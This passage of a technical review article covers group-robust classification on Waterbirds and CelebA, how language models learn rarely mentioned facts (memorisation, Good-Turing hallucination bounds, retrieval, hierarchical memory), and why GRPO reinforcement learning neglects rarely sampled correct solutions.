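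Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, and average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7%. The penalty matters because the network has 2,048 features, about four for every image in the balanced set. On CelebA, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%.

Last-layer retraining can correct how a classifier uses the features its network has learned, but it cannot add new ones. On Waterbirds, the good features came largely from ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird. Retraining the last layer of a network that had seen only ImageNet gave 88.7%. With a network trained from scratch on Waterbirds, the method reached only 53.9%. On CelebA, which has about 34 times as many training images, it reached 85.0% without ImageNet.

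### Who labels the rare group?

Group DRO needs a group label on every training image, and last-layer retraining needs one on every image in the balanced set. For Waterbirds, the researchers already had these labels because they chose the backgrounds. In practice, someone has to suspect a particular shortcut first and then label the images for it.

The group labels don't have to be perfect. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four attributes unrelated to the shortcut, such as glasses and smiling. With the resulting 64 groups, group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ordinary training.

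Waterbirds also makes it unusually easy to choose settings. Its validation set, the images researchers use to compare versions of a model, contains about 1,200 pictures. Sagawa and colleagues put half of each class on each background. With the same mix as the training set, the validation set would have about 14 waterbirds on land, and one picture would change the accuracy on that group by seven points. Last-layer retraining uses the validation set for training as well, which gives it about 125 additional waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set contains. These pictures explain only a small part of its success, since retraining on a balanced part of the original training set gave 90.2%.

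### Guessing the groups

Several methods try to find the rare group from a model's errors. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains a first model, treats the training examples that model misclassifies as a stand-in for the rare group, and gives them more weight when training a second model. If the first model relies on the background, it should mainly misclassify birds on an unusual background for their class.

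Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculated how well this should work. Let ρ be the share of examples on which the shortcut gives the right answer, and ε the share on which the first model departs from the shortcut. The share of rare combinations among the errors is then

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this is about 72%, compared with 5% in the whole training set. The calculation assumes that the first model follows the shortcut almost everywhere. If the model trains long enough to memorise the exceptions, too few errors remain to identify them, so *Just Train Twice* stops its training early.

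Garg and colleagues built a classifier that doesn't use group labels. It sends the examples it gets wrong to a separate branch and repeats the process. One of its "hard" branches collected 82% of the landbirds on water. Other methods group images by their features or by heatmaps of the pixels that influenced the model's answer.

The next table combines figures listed by Kirichenko and colleagues with one for DISC, a method without group labels, from *SAGE* (2026).

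| Method | Group labels needed | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, for choosing settings | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| DISC | None | 88.7% | 93.8% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set, for training and choosing settings | 92.9% | 94.2% |

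So the best methods without group labels on the training images come close to group DRO. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that the test set has 642 waterbirds on land. At 90% accuracy, that leaves an uncertainty of about two points either way, so differences of one or two points mean little. The ordinary network's worst-group accuracy also varies a lot before any correction. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, a penalty ten times stronger lowered it from 74.9% to 24.1%, but last-layer retraining still raised it to 88.0%.

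### Harder versions of the test

Guessing the groups becomes much harder when the training set contains no examples of the rare combination. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compared the usual Waterbirds with a version in which every training bird was on the matching background. Worst-group accuracy fell from 64.9% to 46.4% for ordinary training and from 79.1% to 61.5% for LfF, which trains one model to rely on the shortcut and uses its errors to guide another. Without exceptions in the training data, the first model's errors can't be used to identify the rare combination.

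The examples in a labelled group can also change in ways the label does not capture. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species among the waterbirds on land between training and testing, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped notably.

Delzer and Bender tested methods under conditions closer to medical practice, with little data, a very strong shortcut, and a validation set as skewed as the training set. They ran the methods that need group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from a program that clusters heatmaps. The program worked poorly when the features were complex or the rare group was very small. The validation set also had too few rare images to choose settings reliably. The most consistent method in their comparison, counterfactual knowledge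 distillation, needs no group labels. It alters images just enough to change the model's answer and adds them to the training set, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

Success on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one spurious-correlation dataset often did poorly on another, and recommends choosing a method by its results on the dataset most similar to one's own problem. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models, and found improvements for only some kinds of rare group.

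Yang and colleagues also found that choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well when no group labels were available. But this depends on the validation set's mix of birds and backgrounds. If the mix matched the Waterbirds training set, a model that used only the background would score about 95% on both classes, and worst-class accuracy would not reveal the shortcut.

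## Facts that appear once or twice in the training text

A model can only memorise a fact such as a stranger's birthday, because no rule connects the date to anything else. This differs from image recognition, where memorising 56 unusual pictures does not help a network recognise a new duck in a forest. Large language models learn such facts from a huge collection of text during pretraining, the first and longest stage of their training. Many facts occur in only one or two documents out of billions, so the shortage is of mentions rather than labels, as with word2vec.

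### Counting the documents behind a question

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the number of mentions matters. The researchers took trivia questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" and picked out the main name in the question (Dante) and in the answer (Florence). They then used a program to find such names in 2.1 terabytes of training text and counted the documents that mention both, which they called relevant documents. The count is rough, because when they read one relevant document for each of 300 questions, only 33% contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful.

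Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents in the training text. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. People who could read the relevant text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, so the rarer questions were not simply harder.

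To test whether relevant documents cause the correct answers, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model on a collection of web text. They then grouped questions by how many relevant documents each had, chose 100 from each group, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of the collection) and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, both models did badly and differed little. The experiment is therefore good evidence about well-covered facts, but it can't show how much a model learns from one or two documents.

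Their forecast has aged less well. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose in a straight line with the logarithm of their size. Extending that line, they estimated that matching people would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model. (The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ instead.)

### Obscure facts and current models

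Models far smaller than that now do well on questions drawn from obscure web pages. Pan, Lu and colleagues (*Blind Men and the Elephant*, 2026) tested 32 recent models, without web search, on 1,094 questions from pages that a standard quality filter would discard. Each question has two conflicting answers with support from independent sources. For example, Mother Teresa's date of birth is 26 August 1910 on one page and 27 August on another. The strongest models gave at least one of the two answers, and no wrong one, on 97 to 98% of the questions, but gave both on only about half. Kimi K3, an open model with over a trillion parameters, gave both most often, on 52% of the questions.

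Larger models did much better. In the Qwen3.5 family, the share of questions on which the model gave no verified answer, or added a wrong one, fell from 81% with 2 billion parameters to 8.5% with 397 billion. But the facts in this test, such as Mother Teresa's birthday, are less obscure than the pages. Pan and colleagues kept only questions whose answers they could confirm in other authoritative sources, such as Wikipedia, so most facts that appear in a single document would have been excluded.

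When a model does fail, it may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the article up to the point where the fact appears, then either let it continue the text or asked it about the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article, two in each direction. For example, a model might correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig, but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

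GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of late 2025, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without first reasoning step by step. Storage rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25 points. By reasoning, a model could recall 40 to 65% of the facts it had stored but could not recall directly.

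The tests exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if the model answered all four questions correctly. Developers also tend to favour Wikipedia when choosing training text, so even obscure facts from Wikipedia may appear more often in training than a remark on a blog. Still, the result means that a wrong answer about a rare fact is weak evidence that the model never learned it.

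### Using singletons to estimate what is missing

Some facts never appear in the training text, and the number that appear exactly once, called singletons, indicates how many are missing. Suppose a text contains N statements of people's birthdays, and S of them are about people whose birthday the text states only once. The singleton rate is S/N. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is that the probability that the next such statement will be about someone whose birthday the text hasn't given is about S/N.

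If we remove one of the N statements at random, the chance that the remaining ones don't mention that person's birthday is exactly S/N. A new statement is in almost the same position as the removed one, so the chance that the N statements don't mention its birthday should also be about S/N.

The singleton rate is a share of statements, which can be very different from the share of people whose fact appears only once. If a text gives 1,000 people's birthdays once each and 100 people's birthdays 40 times each, the singleton rate is 20% (1,000 of 5,000 statements), although 91% of the people have their birthday given only once.

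### A lower bound on wrong answers

Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to show that some models must produce false statements at a certain rate. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They assume that:

- each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers and unrelated to the answers to other questions;
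- there is only one way to write each answer;
- the training text contains no errors, only correct answers and cases of "I don't know";
- new questions come up with the same frequencies as in the training text.

Under these assumptions, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ S/N − 2/M − (35 + 6 · ln N)/√N − δ

Here M is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities are from how often the answers occur. For all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/M, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their actual share of the text. This difference is usually small after pretraining, because otherwise raising or lowering all those probabilities together would reduce the model's loss.

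Suppose 20% of birthday statements are singletons. With a billion statements, the second and third terms are each about half a percentage point, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least about 19% of the questions wrong. With a million statements, the third term alone is almost 12 points, and this lower bound falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also proved that, with enough text, some calibrated model has an error rate of about 20%, so the bound is close to the best possible.

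The errors concern people whose birthdays never appeared in the training text, so a model could remember every singleton perfectly and still make all of these errors. The singletons only indicate how common such people are. The real error rate may be higher than the bound if users ask about obscure people more often than the text mentions them.

The argument also doesn't cover every kind of invented fact. The title of a published article usually appears in many places, including other articles, indexes and its authors' CVs, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references. When a model does invent one, the cause may be a lack of capacity or, given the results of Calderon and colleagues, a failure of recall.

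### What "I don't know" changes

A model that always answers "I don't know" never gives a wrong date, which is consistent with the bound. If the training text gives a date in 90% of cases, this model's δ is 0.9, and the lower bound falls below zero. The theorem therefore gives a useful bound for pretrained models that reproduce the frequencies in their text. Later training can make a model abstain instead of giving a wrong answer, but this does not supply the missing fact.

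Most tests discourage abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers simply as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". Under such marking, a random birthday is worth 1/365 of a point on average, which still beats zero. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than a certain percentage sure, and setting the penalty to match. If the required confidence is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). An answer with probability p of being right then scores on average

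p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t. With t = 90%, a mistake costs 9 points, and guessing a birthday loses almost all of them.

Better marking helps only if the model can tell when it is guessing. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, tested this with Pythia, an older open model whose training text is public. They searched that text for the information needed to answer trivia questions. Pythia gave its answers nearly the same probabilities whether or not the text contained that information.

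### When memorising one example pays

Birthdays obviously require memorising. Feldman's argument is that long-tailed data can require it even in ordinary classification, where examples do share features. Ignoring the only example of a subpopulation is harmless if it was an outlier. If the subpopulation recurs, the learner will probably get the later cases wrong too. In his simplified model, this gives

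error rate ≥ best possible error rate + f · (number of singletons the model gets wrong)

where f is the share of future cases that a subpopulation can be expected to make up, given that it appeared exactly once.

In one example of 50,000 pictures, about 8,500 are singletons, meaning each is the only picture from its subpopulation. Each of these subpopulations makes up only about 1 in 100,000 future cases, but together they make up about 8%, so a learner that memorises none of the singletons can lose about 8 percentage points of accuracy. If subpopulation frequencies fell off much faster than under Zipf's law, most singletons would be outliers and memorising them would gain almost nothing.

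The argument depends on examples of one subpopulation revealing little about the others. A model has less to memorise when it can learn the features needed for rare cases from common ones, as it can with many birds.

Strong privacy protection can prevent a model from learning facts that appear in only one training example, while still allowing it to learn common ones. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing any single training example changes the probability of any outcome of training by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose ε = 1 and a birthday appears in one example. Without that example, the model has a 1/365 chance of giving the right date. With it, the chance is at most e/365, or about 0.7%, so the model has learned practically nothing about the date. If six examples contain the date, the factor is e⁶, about 403, and the guarantee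 no longer limits the model's chance of giving the right date.

On Feldman's account, compression (making a model smaller by removing parameters or storing them less precisely) has a similar drawback. It leaves less room for isolated examples, but each is so rare that average accuracy may barely change. The proof doesn't describe any real compression method, so the accuracy a particular model loses has to be measured.

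### The same fact in different words

A model can learn to recite a sentence it has seen many times and still fail to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had one biography in a fixed wording, the models could reproduce the text but answered only about 10% of the questions correctly. When each person had five biographies that varied in wording and sentence order, the models answered about 97% correctly.

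If a person's biography never varies in the training text, the employer's name always follows the same sentences. The model can learn to predict the employer from all of that text together, but a question supplies only the person's name. Varying the wording and order forces the model to connect each detail to the name itself. Allen-Zhu and Li found signs of this inside the models. When a model had been trained on varied text, they could read a person's details from its internal state at the name, but this mostly failed when it had been trained on a single wording.

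When the training text included many differently worded biographies of some people, the models also became much better at answering questions about people who had only one. Apparently they learned a general way of storing personal details that they could apply to people with less coverage.

The evidence on wording from natural text is weaker. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia and recorded which passages mention which people, places and things. Among facts in more than 1,000 passages, those a model got right had both names spelled out more often, rather than replaced by words such as "he" or "the team". Facts in ten passages or fewer always had both names spelled out, so this kind of wording could not explain which of them the model learned.

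Rewriting can turn a small collection of documents into a larger, more varied one. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), Zitong Yang and colleagues started with 265 articles and books totalling about 1.3 million tokens. They used GPT-4, a stronger model than the one they were training, to write several hundred million tokens of new text about the people and things in these documents and how they were connected. After further training on this text, Llama 3 8B correctly answered about 56% of multiple-choice questions about the documents without access to them, up from about 39%. Training on the original documents alone did not help, and simple paraphrases helped much less.

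Some of that gain may come from GPT-4's own knowledge of the documents. Rewriting a fact that has only one source also doesn't verify it, so if the source is wrong, the model is trained on the same error in many wordings.

### More mentions or larger models

Collecting more text of the usual kind adds mentions of a rare fact slowly. Kandpal and colleagues compared five text collections and found that they largely covered the same facts, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A collection five times as large might contain five documents about a fact instead of one, which is still very few. Deliberately repeating facts has more effect. In part 3.3 of their series, published in 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model can store about two bits of information about such facts per parameter if each fact appears 1,000 times in training, and about one bit if each appears 100 times.

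The evidence on whether larger models do better on rare facts is mixed. Gottesman and colleagues could isolate the effect of size because all their models had the same training text. Increasing the size from 170 million to a billion parameters improved accuracy on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but had little effect on rarer ones. The Qwen3.5 results suggest that much larger increases in size help, although the facts in that test were probably less rare. Calderon and colleagues add that larger models store more facts but do not necessarily recall them better.

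### Looking the fact up

Retrieval lets a model answer a question without having memorised the fact. A search program finds passages related to the question, and the model reads them before answering, so a single document can be enough. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy rose most on questions about the rarest facts. Ordinary keyword search also helped, though it was somewhat less likely to find a useful passage for rare facts.

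Kusuma and colleagues built a system that searches the model's own training text for the ten passages most similar to the question. One fine-tuned copy of Pythia checks whether each passage is enough to answer the question, and another answers from the first passage that passes. If none passes, the system outputs "I don't know". The system scored 58.6, compared with 40.1 for the best method without retrieval, on a measure that combines the share of its answers that are correct with the share of answerable questions it answers correctly. The gain was also substantial on questions with few matching documents.

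The judging step is essential. Without it, the copy trained to answer from passages scored only 19.7, because it had learned to treat every passage it received as relevant. Better search would also help, since the score was 68.3 with a passage from the training text already known to contain the answer.

### A separate memory for rare facts

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) kept facts in parameters but reserved some parameters for particular topics. In an ordinary model, a rare fact changes parameters that millions of unrelated documents then change again, which may erase the fact. The researchers sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 groups, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated the division twice more. Groups at several levels of this tree have their own block of extra parameters, which only documents in that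 group can change during training. To answer a question, the model loads the blocks that match the question's topic, which adds about 10% to the parameters in use.

They tested the method on the atomic numbers of the chemical elements. On the 20% of elements that appear least often in the training text, a model with 1.4 billion parameters was 17% accurate without the memory and 83% accurate with it. The gain is large, but this group contains only about 24 elements. Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model with different training, reached 96.6% on all the elements without added memory, so ordinary training can evidently teach these facts too.

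Broader tests of factual knowledge showed a smaller gain. For a model with 410 million parameters, accuracy rose from 40.9% to 45.9%. Training the same model equally long without the memory gave 41.1%, so the extra training explains very little of the improvement. The researchers also compared their memory with retrieval, using the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Accuracy on factual tasks | Storage | Computation |
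|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 46.9% | none | 1× |
| Retrieval from the training text | 46.1% | 70 TB | 2.3× |
| Retrieval from Wikipedia | 49.2% | 21 GB | 1.7× |
| Separate memory | 52.4% | 42 GB | 1.1× |

Retrieval from the training text, which worked well for Kusuma and colleagues, slightly reduced accuracy here. Pythia had 12 billion parameters, and its fine-tuned copies could reject useless passages and answer from good ones. Pouransari and colleagues gave passages to much smaller models without such training. Some of their tasks, such as choosing a sensible way to do a household job, also depend less on looking up a fact. The table therefore doesn't show that memory beats a well-built retrieval system. With the 410-million-parameter model, combining the two scored 45.7%, compared with 44.5% for the separate memory alone and 41.6% for Wikipedia retrieval alone.

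Retrieval looks like the better method so far for a fact that appears in only one document. It needs only one good passage and a search that finds it, and a developer can correct the passage later without retraining the model. The separate memory still has to learn the fact from that one mention, and the experiments with it did not test facts that rare.

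## Reinforcement learning when the right answer is rarely sampled

Pretraining exposes a model to a fact even if it appears only once in the text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples by attempting problems, so a correct solution that it rarely produces may never appear in training. Developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other tasks where a program can check the result, so nobody has to write worked solutions. The model makes several complete attempts, known as rollouts, and training makes the successful ones more probable.

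### Comparing each attempt with its group

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced the widely used method GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) in 2024. It repeats four steps:

1. Sample a group of N attempts at the same problem.
2. Give each attempt a reward r, usually 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not.
3. Compute each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the group.
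4. Change the parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

The advantage is

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

If one of eight attempts is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one gets about −0.38. A rare success therefore has a large effect once the model samples it.

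If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight succeed. Some versions of GRPO also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, and that penalty still applies, but the rewards have no effect. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of such a group is

pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ

If a model solves a problem half the time, the chance that all eight attempts in a group have the same outcome is under 1%. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, that chance is about 99.2%, almost always because all eight fail. The model would need about 693 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success.

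Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, measured how many problems give a model no reward because every sampled attempt fails. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, this was initially 41.7% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 79.2% of those in a harder collection. After one epoch of GRPO, the shares were still 39.3% and 77.5%. When every attempt at a problem fails, they propose using a second model to score the individual steps of each attempt. This raised average accuracy, but the step scores were unreliable on difficult problems, where many correct solutions received low scores.

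### How many successes are enough?

A single success is usually not enough to establish a new behaviour. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with very small language models trained from scratch on text games. In these games, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice. The researchers varied how often players in the pretraining games switched to the hammer at that point.

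During reinforcement learning, the model learned the switch in nine of ten runs with small groups when the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions, but in none of 90 runs when it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer. Training even reduced the small probability that the model had given to the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch. Half did with 35 groups, and nine in ten did with 80. A second success in the same group added little, so 102,400 attempts worked better in groups of 4 than in groups of 256. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch at the 1-in-232 level. Whether an action was too rare to learn in this game therefore depended on the amount of training. The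 threshold of 35 groups also changed with the learning rate, the optimiser and the size of the model, so it is not a rule for other systems.

### Learning from one solution while missing another

Even when a group contains both successes and failures, it may not contain the rare solution. Suppose half of all attempts at a problem are correct, but one particular method of solving it appears in only 2% of attempts. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated the chance that GRPO updates the model without having sampled that method:

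(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

Here μ is the probability that an attempt is correct, and τ is the probability that it uses the rare solution. The first term is the chance that none of the N attempts uses the rare solution. The other two terms subtract the chance that every attempt succeeds by another method and the chance that every attempt fails, because GRPO learns nothing from either kind of group.

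| Attempts per group | Chance of an update that misses the rare solution |
|---|---|
| 2 | 48% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 32 | 52% |
| 256 | 0.6% |

With two attempts per group, half of all groups have equal rewards and produce no update. With eight, about 99% of groups produce an update, but only 15% contain the rare solution. Groups larger than eight hardly produce more updates, but they contain the rare solution more often.

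If training doesn't sample a rare correct solution, that solution can become even rarer, because probabilities must add up to one. Suppose the common solution has a probability of 48%, the rare one 2% and wrong answers 50%. If training raises only the common solution's score until its probability is 80%, the rare solution falls to about 0.8%. Lowering the scores of wrong answers makes the rare solution more likely, so the result depends on which change has the larger effect. Plyusov and colleagues proved, for a simplified model with a separate score for each answer, that unsampled correct answers can lose probability even while correct answers as a whole gain it. In a real language model, different solutions share parameters, so reinforcing one may also make another more likely.

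### Proofs the model rarely finds

Accuracy on a single attempt does not reveal whether a model has lost rare solutions. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. For a problem with success probability p, it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems, and an untrained model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 11% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to 0.01%, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 51%.

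*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) reports this kind of trade-off in mathematical proofs. The researchers trained a model on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, so a proof cannot pass by luck. On theorems held out from training, GRPO clearly improved pass@k for k up to 16, but at large k the model did worse than before GRPO.

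To see why, they ranked the correct proofs in each group by their original probability and checked which had become more probable after training. GRPO often raised the probability of proofs that were already likely but almost never raised the probability of the least likely ones. Those unlikely proofs matter most for pass@k when k is large. If training makes every correct proof 20% more probable, a theorem that the model proves once in 512 attempts goes from about 63% to 70% on pass@512, while a theorem that it proves half the time stays at almost 100%.

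He and colleagues then lowered the reward for likely proofs. If rank counts up from 0 for the most probable attempt in a group of size G, a correct proof receives

r = 1 − 0.25 · (G − rank)/G

and a wrong one still gets 0. The most probable attempt therefore earns 0.75 if it is correct, and the least probable earns almost 1. GRPO normally makes one update on each batch of attempts. The researchers also tried making two or three, because GRPO stops pushing up an attempt once its probability has risen by a set proportion. Likely proofs may reach this limit first, leaving later updates to work on unlikely ones.

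| Training | Theorems solved, of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward and two updates per batch | 8,065 |

These counts come from a single pass through the theorems, so each theorem was new to the model when it made its 32 attempts. The best version solved 358 more theorems than the untrained model, while ordinary GRPO solved 153 more. However, the best version had slightly lower accuracy with one or two attempts. The changed versions also had a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. That penalty alone prevented the decline at large k but brought little improvement over the untrained model.

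The GRPO formula does not explain why training neglects unlikely proofs. It gives equal weight to the same proportional increase in any correct proof's probability, and doubling a tiny probability takes less probability away from other answers than doubling a large one. He et al. suspect the optimiser instead. Adam's treatment of rare tokens shows that an optimiser can affect what a model learns about rare cases, but no version in this experiment changed the optimiser, so their suspicion is untested.

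The experiment probably makes the task look easier than it usually is. The researchers chose theorems that had already been solved by an earlier search that used a great deal of compute, and nearly all the proofs were under 512 tokens. Models that reason at length before answering may behave differently.

### Less weight on problems the model already solves

Plyusov and colleagues tried to protect rare solutions without identifying them. They multiplied every advantage in a group by

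(1 − share of correct attempts)^γ

This is focal weighting, an idea from image recognition. With γ = 0.5, a group with one success in eight keeps about 94% of its weight, while one with seven successes keeps about 35%. Training then changes the model less on problems it already solves most of the time. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Attempts per group | pass@1 | pass@256 |
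|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO | 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO | 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with focal weighting | 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

For ordinary GRPO, pass@256 is lowest with groups of eight, which roughly matches the calculation about missed solutions. But missed alternative solutions cannot fully explain the decline in large-k scores, because these scores also fell in a separate experiment with mazes that each had only one correct path.

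Focal weighting raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3% with no extra attempts. It helped in all nine combinations of three models and three training methods, by 3.9 points on average. But for the model in the table, it only brought pass@256 back to about where it was before training. A lower learning rate produced most of the same gain, with 69.2% on pass@256 and 37.8% on pass@1. Much of the drop in pass@256 may come from changing the model too much, regardless of which solutions the groups contain.

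### Rewarding a rare form of solution

Another approach is to sort the correct attempts by method and give more credit to the rarer methods. Under ordinary GRPO, if seven correct attempts use three methods four times, twice and once, the methods receive 57%, 29% and 14% of the total credit. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, multiplied the advantage of each correct attempt by a weight proportional to

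(number of correct attempts of the same form)^(−0.8)

Before some adjustments that keep the weights from becoming extreme, this changes the shares to about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Earlier work used a second language model to recognise the methods. Cao and colleagues instead searched each solution for 27 kinds of cue, such as a square root, modular arithmetic or the words "consider two cases". Searching for cues made training about 6% slower than ordinary GRPO, while their version with a second model was 62% slower. The cues are a rough guide to the method, since two solutions can use the same operations for different reasons.

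They tested the method on 90 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 47 at least once, compared with 43 after ordinary GRPO. Averaged over all numbers of attempts up to 256, the gains in three training runs with different random seeds were 2.9, 1.9 and 0.6 points. In another comparison, sorting the correct solutions into random groups produced about 40% of the improvement. Recognising similar solutions seems to help, but some of the gain comes from uneven weighting of any kind.

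### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with checkable answers teaches a model to solve new problems. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued that it mainly makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve, because models without this training catch up when given enough attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports such a case. Training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models.

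Some training methods avoid this decline. On the mathematics tests in the table above, the untrained model scored 70.5% on pass@256, compared with 73.2% after training with CISPO, a variant of GRPO, and 76.8% after training with CISPO and focal weighting. In a larger run, a model trained with the best method from He and colleagues proved 88.8% of held-out theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% for the untrained model.

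Scores at large k can also mislead when the grader checks only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. An untrained model may therefore get credit for answers it reached by faulty reasoning. Some studies that also assess the reasoning reach more favourable conclusions about training. However, He and colleagues also found the decline in Lean proofs, which avoid this problem because Lean checks every step.

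If reinforcement learning only made a model's likely outputs likelier, a sampling method that did the same without further training might work just as well. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested such a method with Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems, favouring complete answers in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability. GRPO had raised the model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. The sampling method gave no consistent improvement on AIME, although it helped somewhat on easier problems.

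The untrained model then wrote the solutions, but the trained model chose the token wherever their first choices differed. This affected only about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% by itself. With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, and the trained model alone solved 61.4%. Much of what training added was evidently a few choices that redirected the rest of the solution. The untrained model rarely made those choices itself but could carry out the steps that followed.

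When a model hardly ever samples a correct solution, an outside source can supply one. Cai and colleagues looked for problems that a model solved only after many attempts, or not at all in 256 attempts, and had a stronger model write worked solutions for 20 of them. They trained the first model on these solutions, continued with GRPO, and repeated the process twice. Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose by an average of 9.8 points over the untrained models. This shows that models can learn to solve problems they previously could not, but the worked solutions supplied part of what reinforcement learning had not found.

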